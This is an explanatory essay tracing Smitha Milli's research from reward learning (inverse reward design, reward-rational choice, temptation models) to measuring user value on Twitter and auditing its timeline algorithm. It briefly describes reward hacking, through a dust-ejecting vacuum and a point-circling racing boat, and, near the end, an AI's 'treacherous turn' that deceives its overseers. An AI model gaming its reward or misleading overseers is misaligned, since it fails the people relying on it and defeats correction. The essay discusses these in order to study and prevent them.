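# Smitha Milli's path from reward learning to recommender systems

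## Learning goals from human behaviour, 2016–2022

Smitha Milli is a computer scientist who studies how machines can work out what people want. Milli, who uses they/them pronouns, earned a bachelor's degree and a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, with Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt as doctoral advisers. After a postdoc at Cornell Tech, they moved to FAIR, a research lab at Meta, where they now work. Their early papers are about simulated robots, mostly on small grids, and their later ones are about social-media feeds, comment sections and AI systems whose users disagree with one another. The Foresight Institute's short profile, *Smitha Milli*, lists their current subject as pluralistic alignment (making AI systems work for people whose values and views differ) and the collective governance of AI.

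Milli's interest in goals dates to 2016, when they were an undergraduate. In the acknowledgments of their dissertation, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), they credit the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, who told them it was misguided for AI research to assume a correct objective. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and later sat on Milli's dissertation committee. Milli's undergraduate work with him, Dragan and the graduate student Dylan Hadfield-Menell was about obedience. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, a page of student profiles, the group wanted robots that obey people but don't follow every order, because people sometimes give instructions that go against their own preferences. Such a robot has to estimate what the person wants, and Milli spent much of the next six years studying how to make that estimate.

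### Why hand-written goals fail

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and designers build a machine to maximise that score. For Go the rule is easy to write, because the only goal is to win. For a self-driving car, designers have to decide how much weight to give to keeping a distance from other cars, obeying the speed limit and reaching the destination, and those weights have to produce sensible driving even on roads the designers didn't have in mind.

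A machine that maximises a score may damage things its designers forgot to include in that score. AI researchers call this a negative side effect. They call it reward hacking when the machine finds a way to score well without doing the job. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust can eject the dust and collect it again, and a boat in a racing game circled in place to gather points instead of winning the race.

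In reward learning, an algorithm estimates the reward function from what people do or say, so nobody has to write it by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, one of the most established forms, a person demonstrates a task and the algorithm looks for reward functions under which that demonstration would have been a good choice. To do this, the algorithm needs a model of how people's behaviour depends on their goals. Researchers have to write that model by hand, and they can run into the same difficulty as when writing a reward function.

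### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a designer who writes down a reward function but gets it slightly wrong. Alice, an engineer, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards reaching the target and mildly penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered and her reward function doesn't account for. A robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

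They proposed treating what Alice wrote as a proxy reward, a function that only approximates what she wants, and interpreting it as evidence of her goals in light of the environments she had in mind. They assumed that a designer is likely to pick a given proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in those environments, which implies nothing about how it would perform in others.

In the mathematics, a reward function is a list of weights w on features of the robot's path, such as how many grass cells it crosses. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that w is what the designer really wanted:

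P(w | proxy, training world) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the average feature count the robot collects when it follows the proxy in the training world, so w·φ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β represents how competent the researchers assume the designer to be. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer might have written, which stops the inference from favouring weights that make all behaviour look good.

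The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero whatever proxy Alice writes. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and it drops out of the formula. As long as the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot's belief about lava stays the same as its prior. The robot ends up confident about dirt and grass but uncertain about lava, as it should be.

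But uncertainty alone does not change the robot's behaviour, because a robot that maximises average reward over its beliefs acts as if it were certain of the average belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of plausible reward weights and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The worst case depends on where the zero point of the reward scale is set. In a preliminary comparison, setting it at the average behaviour from the training world worked best.

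Computing Z(w) exactly is infeasible because each alternative proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. In one of their two approximations, the robot in effect works out what it would do under the proxy in the training world, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched a lava cell. When given a direct indicator for each terrain, the robot that used the inference avoided lava, while the robot that took its reward literally crossed it. The method also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings during training but not at test time, when one read lava as the target and the other read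 it as grass. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

A harder test replaced the terrain indicators with 50 raw numbers per cell, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The results were close to those of the easier test when the designer fitted the proxy directly to those numbers. Every method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell a target.

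These results are encouraging, but they come from toy problems. No human designer took part, and in the easier conditions the researchers drew the proxy at random. The method assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the available features. It also assumes that designers' errors are independent, though real errors are probably systematic. Worst-case planning also avoids anything unfamiliar, even if it is good, such as the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. The researchers expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions.

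### One model for many kinds of feedback

By 2020 researchers had proposed ways to learn rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, pushes on a robot's arm and presses of an off switch, each with its own mathematics. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argued that nearly all of them fit one pattern, in which a person chooses from a set of options, often unstated, and does so approximately well for the reward they have in mind.

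To apply the idea, a researcher specifies two things. The option set is everything the person could have done instead. The grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour, which is necessary because a reward function scores what the robot does and has no score for a sentence or a button press. With both in hand, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of c)

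where r is the reward function and β again stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. Jeon and colleagues also derived the formula from a picture of people as satisficers, who settle for something good enough. Among all distributions with a given average shortfall from the best option, this one builds in the fewest further assumptions.

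A robot can learn what a person wants from whether they press its off switch, even though the switch looks like a poor signal. Pressing it stands for "the robot's path so far, then standing still", and leaving it alone stands for the robot's full plan. Suppose standing still is worth 0, the plan is worth either −3 or +1 with equal prior probability, and β = 1. If the plan is worth −3, the person presses the switch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 0.95. If it is worth +1, the probability is 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. After a press, the robot's belief that the plan was bad rises from 0.50 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 0.78. Leaving the switch alone is even more informative, because the belief then falls to 0.06. The robot can use these conclusions in later tasks, whereas a plain off switch would only have stopped it this once.

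The 0.78 depends heavily on β. With β = 3, the same press would give 0.95, and the press alone is not enough to determine which β is right.

Other kinds of feedback differ only in how one fills in the two parts:

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two robot paths | The two paths | The paths themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have shown | The paths themselves |
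| Gives an instruction ("avoid the rug") | The instructions they might have given | Any path that fits the words |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward, punishment | What the robot did; what the person had expected |
| Writes a proxy reward | The proxies they might have written | The robot's behaviour in the training world under each |
| Leaves a room in some state | The states they might have left it in | The past human actions that lead to each state |

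Inverse reward design is one row in the table. The row on instructions shows why the unchosen options matter. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

Jeon and colleagues pointed out that when nobody writes down the options, the researcher may guess the set wrongly and so infer the wrong reward. Fitting some kinds of feedback to the formula also takes work. For the state of a room, they had to alter the original method slightly.

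### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

A shared formula lets a robot combine signals by multiplying their probabilities and calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight simulated grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The hidden reward was a weighting of three colours. Over ten rounds, the algorithm asked a simulated person for a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to rule out more candidate rewards. The researchers averaged the results over 50 hidden rewards.

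Demonstrations ruled out many candidate reward functions at the start and then stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually identified the reward more precisely. An algorithm that could use both ended with lower regret (the reward lost by acting on the learned function instead of the true one) than demonstrations alone, and it needed fewer rounds than comparisons alone. Two other groups, one working on Atari games and one on motion planning, had already chosen by hand to use demonstrations first and then comparisons. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment shows how much information each kind of feedback holds in principle, but not how well the combination works with people who make mistakes.

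In a separate case study with a simulated robot arm, the researchers began with a proxy reward that produced good movements in two training scenes. Many other rewards fitted those movements equally well but brought the arm too close to a person or a table in two new scenes. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out all of these rewards. Researchers still work on the problem of many rewards fitting the same behaviour, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) cites both of these early papers.

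When a person can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also informative. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably saw something worse than a small error. Jeon and colleagues modelled this "meta-choice" with the same formula and found that it improved the inference. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random and the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot's regret was high.

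### When the model of the person is wrong

That last result reflects a concern that runs through the rest of the dissertation. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant announcement, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, already described Milli's research as learning what users prefer despite "irrationalities" in their behaviour. That same year, Milli and Dragan studied people who are teaching a robot. A teacher may take an odd route across the grass to show that grass is allowed, and a robot that expects teaching will infer more from each step than one that takes people at face value.

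Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where a person and a robot share a payoff, the robot does at least as well when it mistakes a teacher for someone simply doing the task as when it makes the opposite mistake. They assumed only that the robot responds optimally to its model of the person and that teaching does not make the person less helpful to a robot that does not expect teaching.

They then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants, some of whom were told to teach. With people who were not teaching, the robot that expected lessons did worse, as the theorem implies. Surprisingly, it had no advantage with the teachers either. It was slightly less accurate than the face-value robot, though the difference was not significant. Some of the gap, but far from all of it, arose because only 70% of the participants told to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher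 than like the model of someone pursuing the reward directly.

A more accurate model of people may not fix this. Milli tried a blended model that predicted the teachers' behaviour far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They also constructed a small case in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at recovering the goal behind it. They warned that reward learning could trade the problem of specifying rewards for an "equally, if not more, difficult problem of human specification".

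### Temptation and reflective preferences

In chapter 6 of the dissertation, Milli addressed a more fundamental limit than noise. Reward-rational choice does not separate what people want on reflection from what they want in the moment. For example, a dieter hides the biscuits at the back of the cupboard but sometimes eats them anyway. A robot that treats every lapse as evidence about the dieter's goals may conclude that the dieter wants the biscuits and move them to the kitchen table.

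Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people choose, click or watch, from *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. The dieter is a problem for anyone who treats revealed preferences as true preferences. Milli analysed such cases with a model that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001. In this model, a person first chooses a menu while thinking calmly at home, for instance by picking a restaurant, and then chooses a dish from that menu at the table, where they face temptation.

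Each dish has a commitment utility c, its worth to the person on reflection, and a temptation utility t. At the table people choose whatever maximises u = c + t. At home they value a menu at

max(c + t) − max t

with both maxima taken over the dishes on it. The subtracted term is the price of temptation. People pay it even when they resist, because a salad is less enjoyable when one has to choose it over a cake. On a menu with one dish the temptation terms cancel and only c remains.

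Take two people and two dishes, with the numbers in the order salad, cake:

| | c | t | u = c + t | Value of {salad} | Value of {salad, cake} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Person B | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

A and B have the same u, so both always eat the cake, and records of their dinners can't distinguish them. But A would rather have had salad, while B really wants the cake, despite finding salad more tempting. If they choose beforehand between a restaurant that serves only salad and one that serves both salad and cake, A picks the first and B picks the second.

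Milli proved that this holds in general. Take any set of choices from menus, however large. There is always another possible person who would have made every one of those choices and whose reflective ranking of the items is exactly the reverse. It follows that no algorithm can recover reflective preferences from such choices alone, and more data of the same kind does not help. The construction is short: number the items from best to worst by c, give item number i a new commitment utility of i, and set its new temptation utility to u − i, so that the sum stays the same. (The printed proof uses −i in place of i, which would preserve the ranking. With the sign corrected the argument goes through.)

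Comparisons between menus do provide the missing information, and relatively few are needed. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but the value of a menu depends on only two of its items, the one the person would choose and the most tempting one. There are therefore at most n(n + 1)/2 distinct classes of menu for n items, or 55 for ten. Comparing {x} and {y} with {x, y} shows which item the person would choose and which tempts them more, so an ordinary sorting procedure can recover both rankings. Milli's algorithm finds the complete ranking of menus in O(n² log n) comparisons, meaning that the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to n² log n. If a small share of wrongly ordered pairs is acceptable, O(n log n) comparisons are enough.

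It is less clear how far this carries over to real people. The chapter is theoretical, with no human subjects, and the algorithm requires exact answers. It also assumes that people foresee their own weakness. A dieter who wrongly believes they will resist the cake may see no reason to avoid it, and the algorithm would then infer the wrong preferences. People can also want fewer options for other reasons. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), an economics paper on preferences over menus, considers regret as well as temptation. A person may avoid the longer menu because they dread regretting what they passed up. The paper combines menu preferences with choices from menus because the two together reveal more about a person than either does alone.

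A comparison between menus can express either a stated or a revealed preference. The preference is stated if the dieter only answers a question about restaurants, and revealed if they walk past the restaurant with the cakes, a choice made earlier in the evening and in a calmer state. The dissertation turns next to social media, where Milli's own example is a user who blocks provocative accounts to avoid being tempted to look at them later.

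## Measuring what Twitter users value, and the reasons for the turn, 2019–2022

Social-media companies have plenty of data on users' revealed preferences because they record what users click, share and reply to. Most recommender systems, the software that chooses which items to show a person, rank items by the predicted chance of such engagement. But people may reply to a post because it made them angry, click on it to find out what it is, or keep watching videos out of temptation. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed optimizing instead for the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. Milli did this work as an intern at Twitter (now X), where Luca Belli worked and Hardt was a paid consultant.

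### One trusted signal

The usual objective is a weighted sum of user actions, in which a reply counts for more than a click and a retweet for more than a reply. Engineers choose the weights, and it is hard to tell whether the result matches what anyone means by value. The right weights also change over time. For example, after Twitter began playing videos automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that the user wanted to.

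Milli and colleagues borrowed an approach from measurement theory, which social scientists use to quantify things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life or political ideology. They treated value as a hidden variable that is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and each behaviour as evidence about it. To learn how strong each piece of evidence is, they needed one behaviour whose meaning they were willing to assume, which they called the anchor variable. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on an item they value.

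Suppose users press the button on 20% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 6% of the notifications they clicked, then they didn't value 0.06/0.20, or 30%, of those notifications, so the probability that a user values a clicked notification is 0.7. This calculation doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how much a click is worth.

The full method rests on three assumptions about the anchor:

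1. Whatever else the user did, the chance that they press the button depends on whether they value the item. Otherwise a press would carry no information.
2. The anchor comes last, in the sense that pressing it does not influence any of the other behaviours.
3. Once the user has pressed it, whatever led up to the press adds nothing about value. A press after a click is exactly as strong a sign as a press without one.

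Milli and colleagues defended the third assumption by arguing that people give such strong feedback only when they are confident. They proved that if all three assumptions hold, the recorded behaviour and a few other inputs determine the probability of value for every combination of behaviours.

### What the model made of clicks and replies

The researchers applied the method to notifications that Twitter's algorithms select, such as "Users A, B and C just liked this tweet". A user can open one from the phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab, and can then reply to, retweet or favourite (like) the tweet, or linger on it. They drew a network of which behaviours depend on which, and fitted it to three days of data on all user interactions with these notifications.

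Milli and colleagues had to guess some of the inputs. They set the prior probability that a user values a notification at 0.5, a choice they considered unimportant because it only rescales the results. They also had to estimate how often people click on or open notifications they value and ones they don't. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users clicked on, say, 4% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, the estimated click rate would be 4% for unvalued notifications and 16% for valued ones, since 10 is the average of 4 and 16. They called this a rough heuristic and noted that if Twitter had tuned the algorithm for clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value.

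The table gives the probability that a user values a notification, given that they took a particular action on it. The first column of figures comes from a version of the network without links from "click" and "open" to the anchor.

| Behaviour | Without the links | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opens it from the home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watches a video in the tweet | 0.254 | 0.772 |
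| Follows a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replies | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourites | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweets | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingers for more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

Without the links, a click lowers the estimated probability of value below the prior of 0.5, so it counts as evidence that the user did *not* value the notification. Milli and colleagues traced this to the way people use the button. Users can press "See less often" without clicking on the notification, but they are more likely to press it after clicking, probably because they want to see what they are judging. In the toy case, suppose the true rate of pressing is 40% among notifications that users clicked on but didn't value. The same 6% then implies that only 15% of clicked notifications were unvalued, so the probability that a clicked notification was valued is 0.85 instead of 0.7.

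But once the correction makes clicks and opens causes of the anchor in the model, the anchor no longer determines their scores, which follow almost entirely from the guessed inputs. With the illustrative click rates above, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.16/0.10 = 0.8 however often people press the button. The 0.652 for a click therefore mostly reflects how much more often people clicked on notifications that Twitter's algorithm had chosen, which is close to the engagement signal that the researchers wanted to avoid. The anchor still helps determine the scores for replies, favourites and the other later behaviours.

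The full model also captured a pattern that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value when the user entered the app through the notification (0.906), but not when they clicked the notification while already in the app (0.641), since they might have stayed anyway.

Other results are harder to take at face value. The paper opens with people who reply because they are angry, yet it gives a reply a score of 0.932. The anchor, "See less often", detects only the dissatisfaction that people report. Someone who is enjoying a quarrel or who keeps watching out of temptation has no reason to press it, so the anchor can't distinguish them from a satisfied user.

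### Checks that remained

Papers on recommender systems usually report whether a new method raises engagement. Milli and colleagues did not, because engagement can't be used to judge a measure of value that is supposed to differ from it. They used the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that describes five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. They collected one kind by checking whether the relationships inside the model looked as expected, and found, for instance, that a favourite counts for more than a click, as it should. This is fairly weak evidence, since they had added the links from click and open after seeing the earlier version fail the same check.

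They did not test whether the scores agree with what users say they value in surveys. They also did not rank anything by the measure, so the paper doesn't show whether people would complain less, or leave Twitter less often, if the measure replaced engagement. They listed both as further checks, along with research into why people press particular buttons. Some users favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a favourite would have made a poor anchor.

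Measuring the effect of a new ranking would probably take a randomised experiment. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) compared the results of four such experiments on Twitter, each with millions of users, to estimates based on who had switched a setting off. The estimates were adjusted for up to twelve account characteristics. For personalised emails, phone notifications and timelines, they implied that personalisation reduces time on Twitter, when it actually increases it. For a filter on low-quality notifications, they overstated the effect by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

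### Reasons on record

Milli does not seem to have published a first-person account of why they moved from robots to social media. The description of their 2022 talk *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, repeats the paper's abstract. Their short biography for the Foresight Institute gives their current subject but no history. In the dissertation's acknowledgments, Milli thanks their advisers for their patience during a "meandering journey" but doesn't explain why their research changed direction.

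The work itself, however, does have stated reasons. The one Milli gives in the first person is Stuart Russell's criticism of AI that takes its objective for granted. This explains Milli's interest in learning objectives in general, and it applies to a feed that maximises clicks as much as to a robot, but Milli does not say that it led them to Twitter.

The dissertation adds a technical reason for treating recommender systems as a separate case. Social-media users may want followers, friends, information or money, and it is unclear how replying in one conversation affects any of these later. Milli expected people to depart from any explicit model of rational behaviour in ways that researchers would not foresee. Reward-rational choice needs such a model for every kind of behaviour, whereas the anchor method needs one only for a single strong signal. Milli explains the Twitter work in these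 terms, presenting it as an extension of the reward-learning project. In their study of the four experiments, Milli and colleagues described a related "Catch-22". Platforms give users more control partly because nobody has an adequate model of what users want, but drawing causal conclusions from users' choices requires such a model.

The reason given in the Twitter paper for the turn to recommender systems is the gap between engagement and what users value. The reason is also practical, since companies were already optimising engagement for very large numbers of people.

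Milli was also interested in who sets a system's objective. In July 2020 they co-organised a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the joint description, *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020) wrote that designers typically have far more power over a system than the people it affects, and that recommender platforms shape their users' preferences. If that is right, even a perfect measure of what users value today would not settle what a platform should do. Open Philanthropy gave the workshop $370 and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. A year earlier it had described Milli's goal as more "value-aligned" machine learning, and had listed the way people adapt strategically to a system's decisions among the difficulties Milli studied.

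By the time Milli was a postdoc, the stated aim had widened. A profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute describes it as creating algorithms that "help promote constructive conversation and bridge divides among people". A score for one user's satisfaction with one notification does not capture how users treat one another.

Twitter may have appealed to Milli because it had millions of real users, while the earlier experiments had relied largely on simulated people, but this is an inference that none of these sources confirms. The sources also contain no evidence that Milli had changed their mind about the risks of AI or given up on reward learning. The dates don't suggest a clean break either, since the paper on reward-rational choice and the first Twitter paper both came out in 2020.

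### Recommenders as practice for advanced AI

In 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made a general case for this kind of work in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, arguing that it would help to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A commenter later linked Milli's Twitter paper under the essay as "somewhat related", but there is no sign that the essay influenced Milli.

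Vendrov and Nixon claimed that the two problems share technical parts. Both kinds of system have to withstand manipulation, and recommenders already face intelligence agencies and companies trying to game their rankings. Both need methods for learning values from ordinary language, making good use of scarce human feedback, explaining their decisions and asking people what they want. Because recommenders already have billions of users, researchers would learn which ideas fail sooner than they would in toy environments. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for AGI, but they could also imagine 0.1% or 90%, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence" that their calculations meant anything.

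Milli's work supports the claim about shared problems better than the claim about fast feedback. Like inverse reward design, the anchor method tries to infer what people want from unreliable evidence, and it uses real behaviour on a scale that no grid world offers. But the feedback that arrives quickly is mostly engagement. Milli and colleagues could fit their model to three days of data, but they had no quick way to find out whether it measured value. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender described the same difficulty in the comments on the essay, asking what it would show about people's true preferences if recommendations based on their stated preferences made more of them cancel their subscriptions. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, adds that these systems are so large that testing them in deployment is expensive and risky, and so proposes studying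 a simple model instead.

Several commenters thought the main obstacle was not technical. One wrote that the algorithms already maximise engagement, as their creators intended, and called alignment a "coordination / political problem". Another recalled that Netflix had once seemed to aim for high user ratings but had since moved to less aligned metrics. Someone replied in the discussion that most companies would optimise for user value, even at some cost to growth, if they had a well-validated way to measure it. Milli's measure was a candidate, but it had not been well validated, and the paper reports no plan by Twitter to adopt it.

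Rohin Shah, who wrote for the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to the indirect route. He thought people whose real concern is AGI should do whatever seems best for AGI alignment, which he expected would not be recommender work. He also found the evidence that recommenders cause serious harm unconvincing, and the essay was later updated with a note conceding that this evidence was weak.

The comparison seems weakest on deception, because a feed-ranking algorithm offers little practice with a capable system that understands its overseers and misleads them. In the comments, one of the essay's two authors pointed out that some recommenders learn by trial and error and can carry out new sequences of actions. Shah replied that most such systems are better described as repeating what worked before. Vendrov and Nixon recognised a version of the problem, worrying that success with recommenders might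 create false confidence before a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that behaved well while weak stops doing so once it is strong. Milli's method would not detect this. It relies on users pressing a button when they notice that they don't value something, and they would not press it if the system could mislead them about what they were seeing.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Milli on inverse reward design, regards misaligned feeds and misaligned advanced AI as variants of one problem, according to *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, a 2025 article from the site Foom. He had already applied to recommenders his mathematical model of people who can express their goals to an AI only through proxies, which Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021) discusses. The comparison seems right for badly chosen objectives, because a click count stands in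 for what users value much as Alice's reward function stood in for what she wanted from her robot. It doesn't answer the objection about deception. The two cases also differ because Alice made a mistake in specifying her own goals, whereas a platform that profits from engagement may be getting what it wants. The Foom article raises this point too, asking whether alignment was ever meant to do more than make AI serve the companies that control it. If it wasn't, a better measure of value will help users only when the platform has some reason to use it.

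## The audit of Twitter's timeline and later tests, 2023–2026

Milli's first Twitter paper did not compare its scores with what users said they valued. In February 2023 Milli, by then a postdoc, and five collaborators, including Dragan and the Berkeley graduate student Micah Carroll, ran a survey on the gap between engagement and stated preferences. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gives people more divisive posts than they would choose for themselves. CHAI funded the study, according to the preprint of the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

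### Telling choice from impulse

Earlier researchers had found that emotional and hostile tweets get more engagement. That doesn't show the algorithm is to blame, because users may follow accounts that post such tweets. Similarly, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected its recommendations of leading them there.

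The usual remedy is to compare the algorithm's selection with the reverse-chronological timeline, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Milli and colleagues thought this was not enough, because someone who follows a politician may prefer the angry posts to the dull ones and have no setting to say so. The algorithm would then be giving them what they would have picked themselves. The researchers therefore also asked people about each post. If engagement is a good guide to what people say they want, users should also prefer a timeline built for engagement when surveyed.

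The researchers recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, while an overlay hid them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, the two sets shared 2.35 tweets. Participants then rated all the tweets one by one in random order. They said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also reported its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about the left and the right. Over four rounds, 806 people completed 1,730 surveys. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not choose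 their tests after seeing the results.

### What the algorithm changed

The effects are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely participants' average ratings of the chronological timeline varied from person to person. An effect of +0.5 means that the algorithm raised the average by half an SD. The effect of +0.24 on out-group animosity meant that the share of tweets hostile to the opposing political side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%.

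Compared with the chronological timeline, the tweets chosen by the algorithm were more partisan (+0.24) and contained more out-group animosity (+0.24). They also expressed more anger (+0.47), especially the political tweets (+0.75). Participants felt worse about their political out-group after reading them (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Expressed happiness hardly differed, although the researchers had expected it to be higher too. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets in place of the readers, and its labels again showed more anger, partisanship and animosity.

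Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (+0.06), but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological timeline (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm keeps people on the site for longer, so time spent and stated preferences conflict, at least for politics. The gap is modest, though, and people still wanted most of the political tweets that the algorithm chose. On a scale from −1 (don't want tweets like this) to +1 (do want them), political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological timeline and 0.47 in the algorithm's.

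The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, and anger rose most (+0.27). For political tweets alone, only anger clearly increased. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back, and people presumably come back to what makes them feel good.

The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. In it, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, against 33% and 43% in a 2020 national election survey. This probably matters less for the main political results than it might seem, because the increases in partisanship and animosity and the worse feelings about the other side appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The ratings are harder to interpret. People may say they don't want hostile posts because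 that is the respectable answer. The algorithm also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and users may like political posts from strangers less, regardless of how hostile the posts are.

A newer audit addresses the point about strangers by looking only at posts from accounts that users followed. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values that users said they held. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm favoured within those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans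 (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the algorithm to show people posts that fit their values poorly. The posts that people favourited or reposted fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats slightly contradicted them. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. If people reply to argue, the algorithm may learn to show them more posts they will argue with. This adds to the doubt about the high score that Milli's earlier model gave to replies, but the evidence is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 recorded engagements, or about 65, and nobody has yet tested the proposed feedback loop directly.

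### A timeline ranked by stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated a different algorithm. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they subtracted half a point from any tweet with out-group animosity. A hostile tweet the user wanted still ranked above a tweet that left them indifferent, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets the user had rated equally.

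The table compares all three rankings with the chronological timeline, in SD:

| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preferences | Stated preferences, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Feeling about own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
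| Feeling about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking by stated preferences removed most of the extra anger and partisanship, but largely in ways that favoured the reader's own side. Readers got fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own. They objected mainly to insults aimed at their own side, so hostility towards the other side stayed almost the same, at 33% of political tweets compared with 34% under Twitter's algorithm.

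This result contrasts with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, *Automating Automaticity* (2023), in which ranking by engagement showed users more posts from people of their own race or religion and ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer. Agan and colleagues attribute the effect of engagement ranking to fast, automatic bias, which people correct when they stop to think. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different because people favour their own side even on reflection. If so, asking users what they want will not remove that preference.

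The small pool makes the simulation hard to interpret. A platform chooses from far more than twenty posts, and users might welcome civil posts from the other side if any were available. About half the pool also came from the engagement algorithm. Ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would score roughly midway between the two original timelines, at about +0.24 for authors' anger and −0.09 for feelings about the other side. Ranking by stated preferences does clearly better than a random draw on anger, but not on feelings about the other side.

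The variant with the tie-break halved hostility towards the other side, to 17% of political tweets, and satisfied users' stated preferences just as well. But the improvement came from a rule that the researchers had added without users asking for it. Users were often indifferent between a hostile tweet and a civil one, so the researchers could apply their own judgement about what is good for public debate without making the timeline less satisfying.

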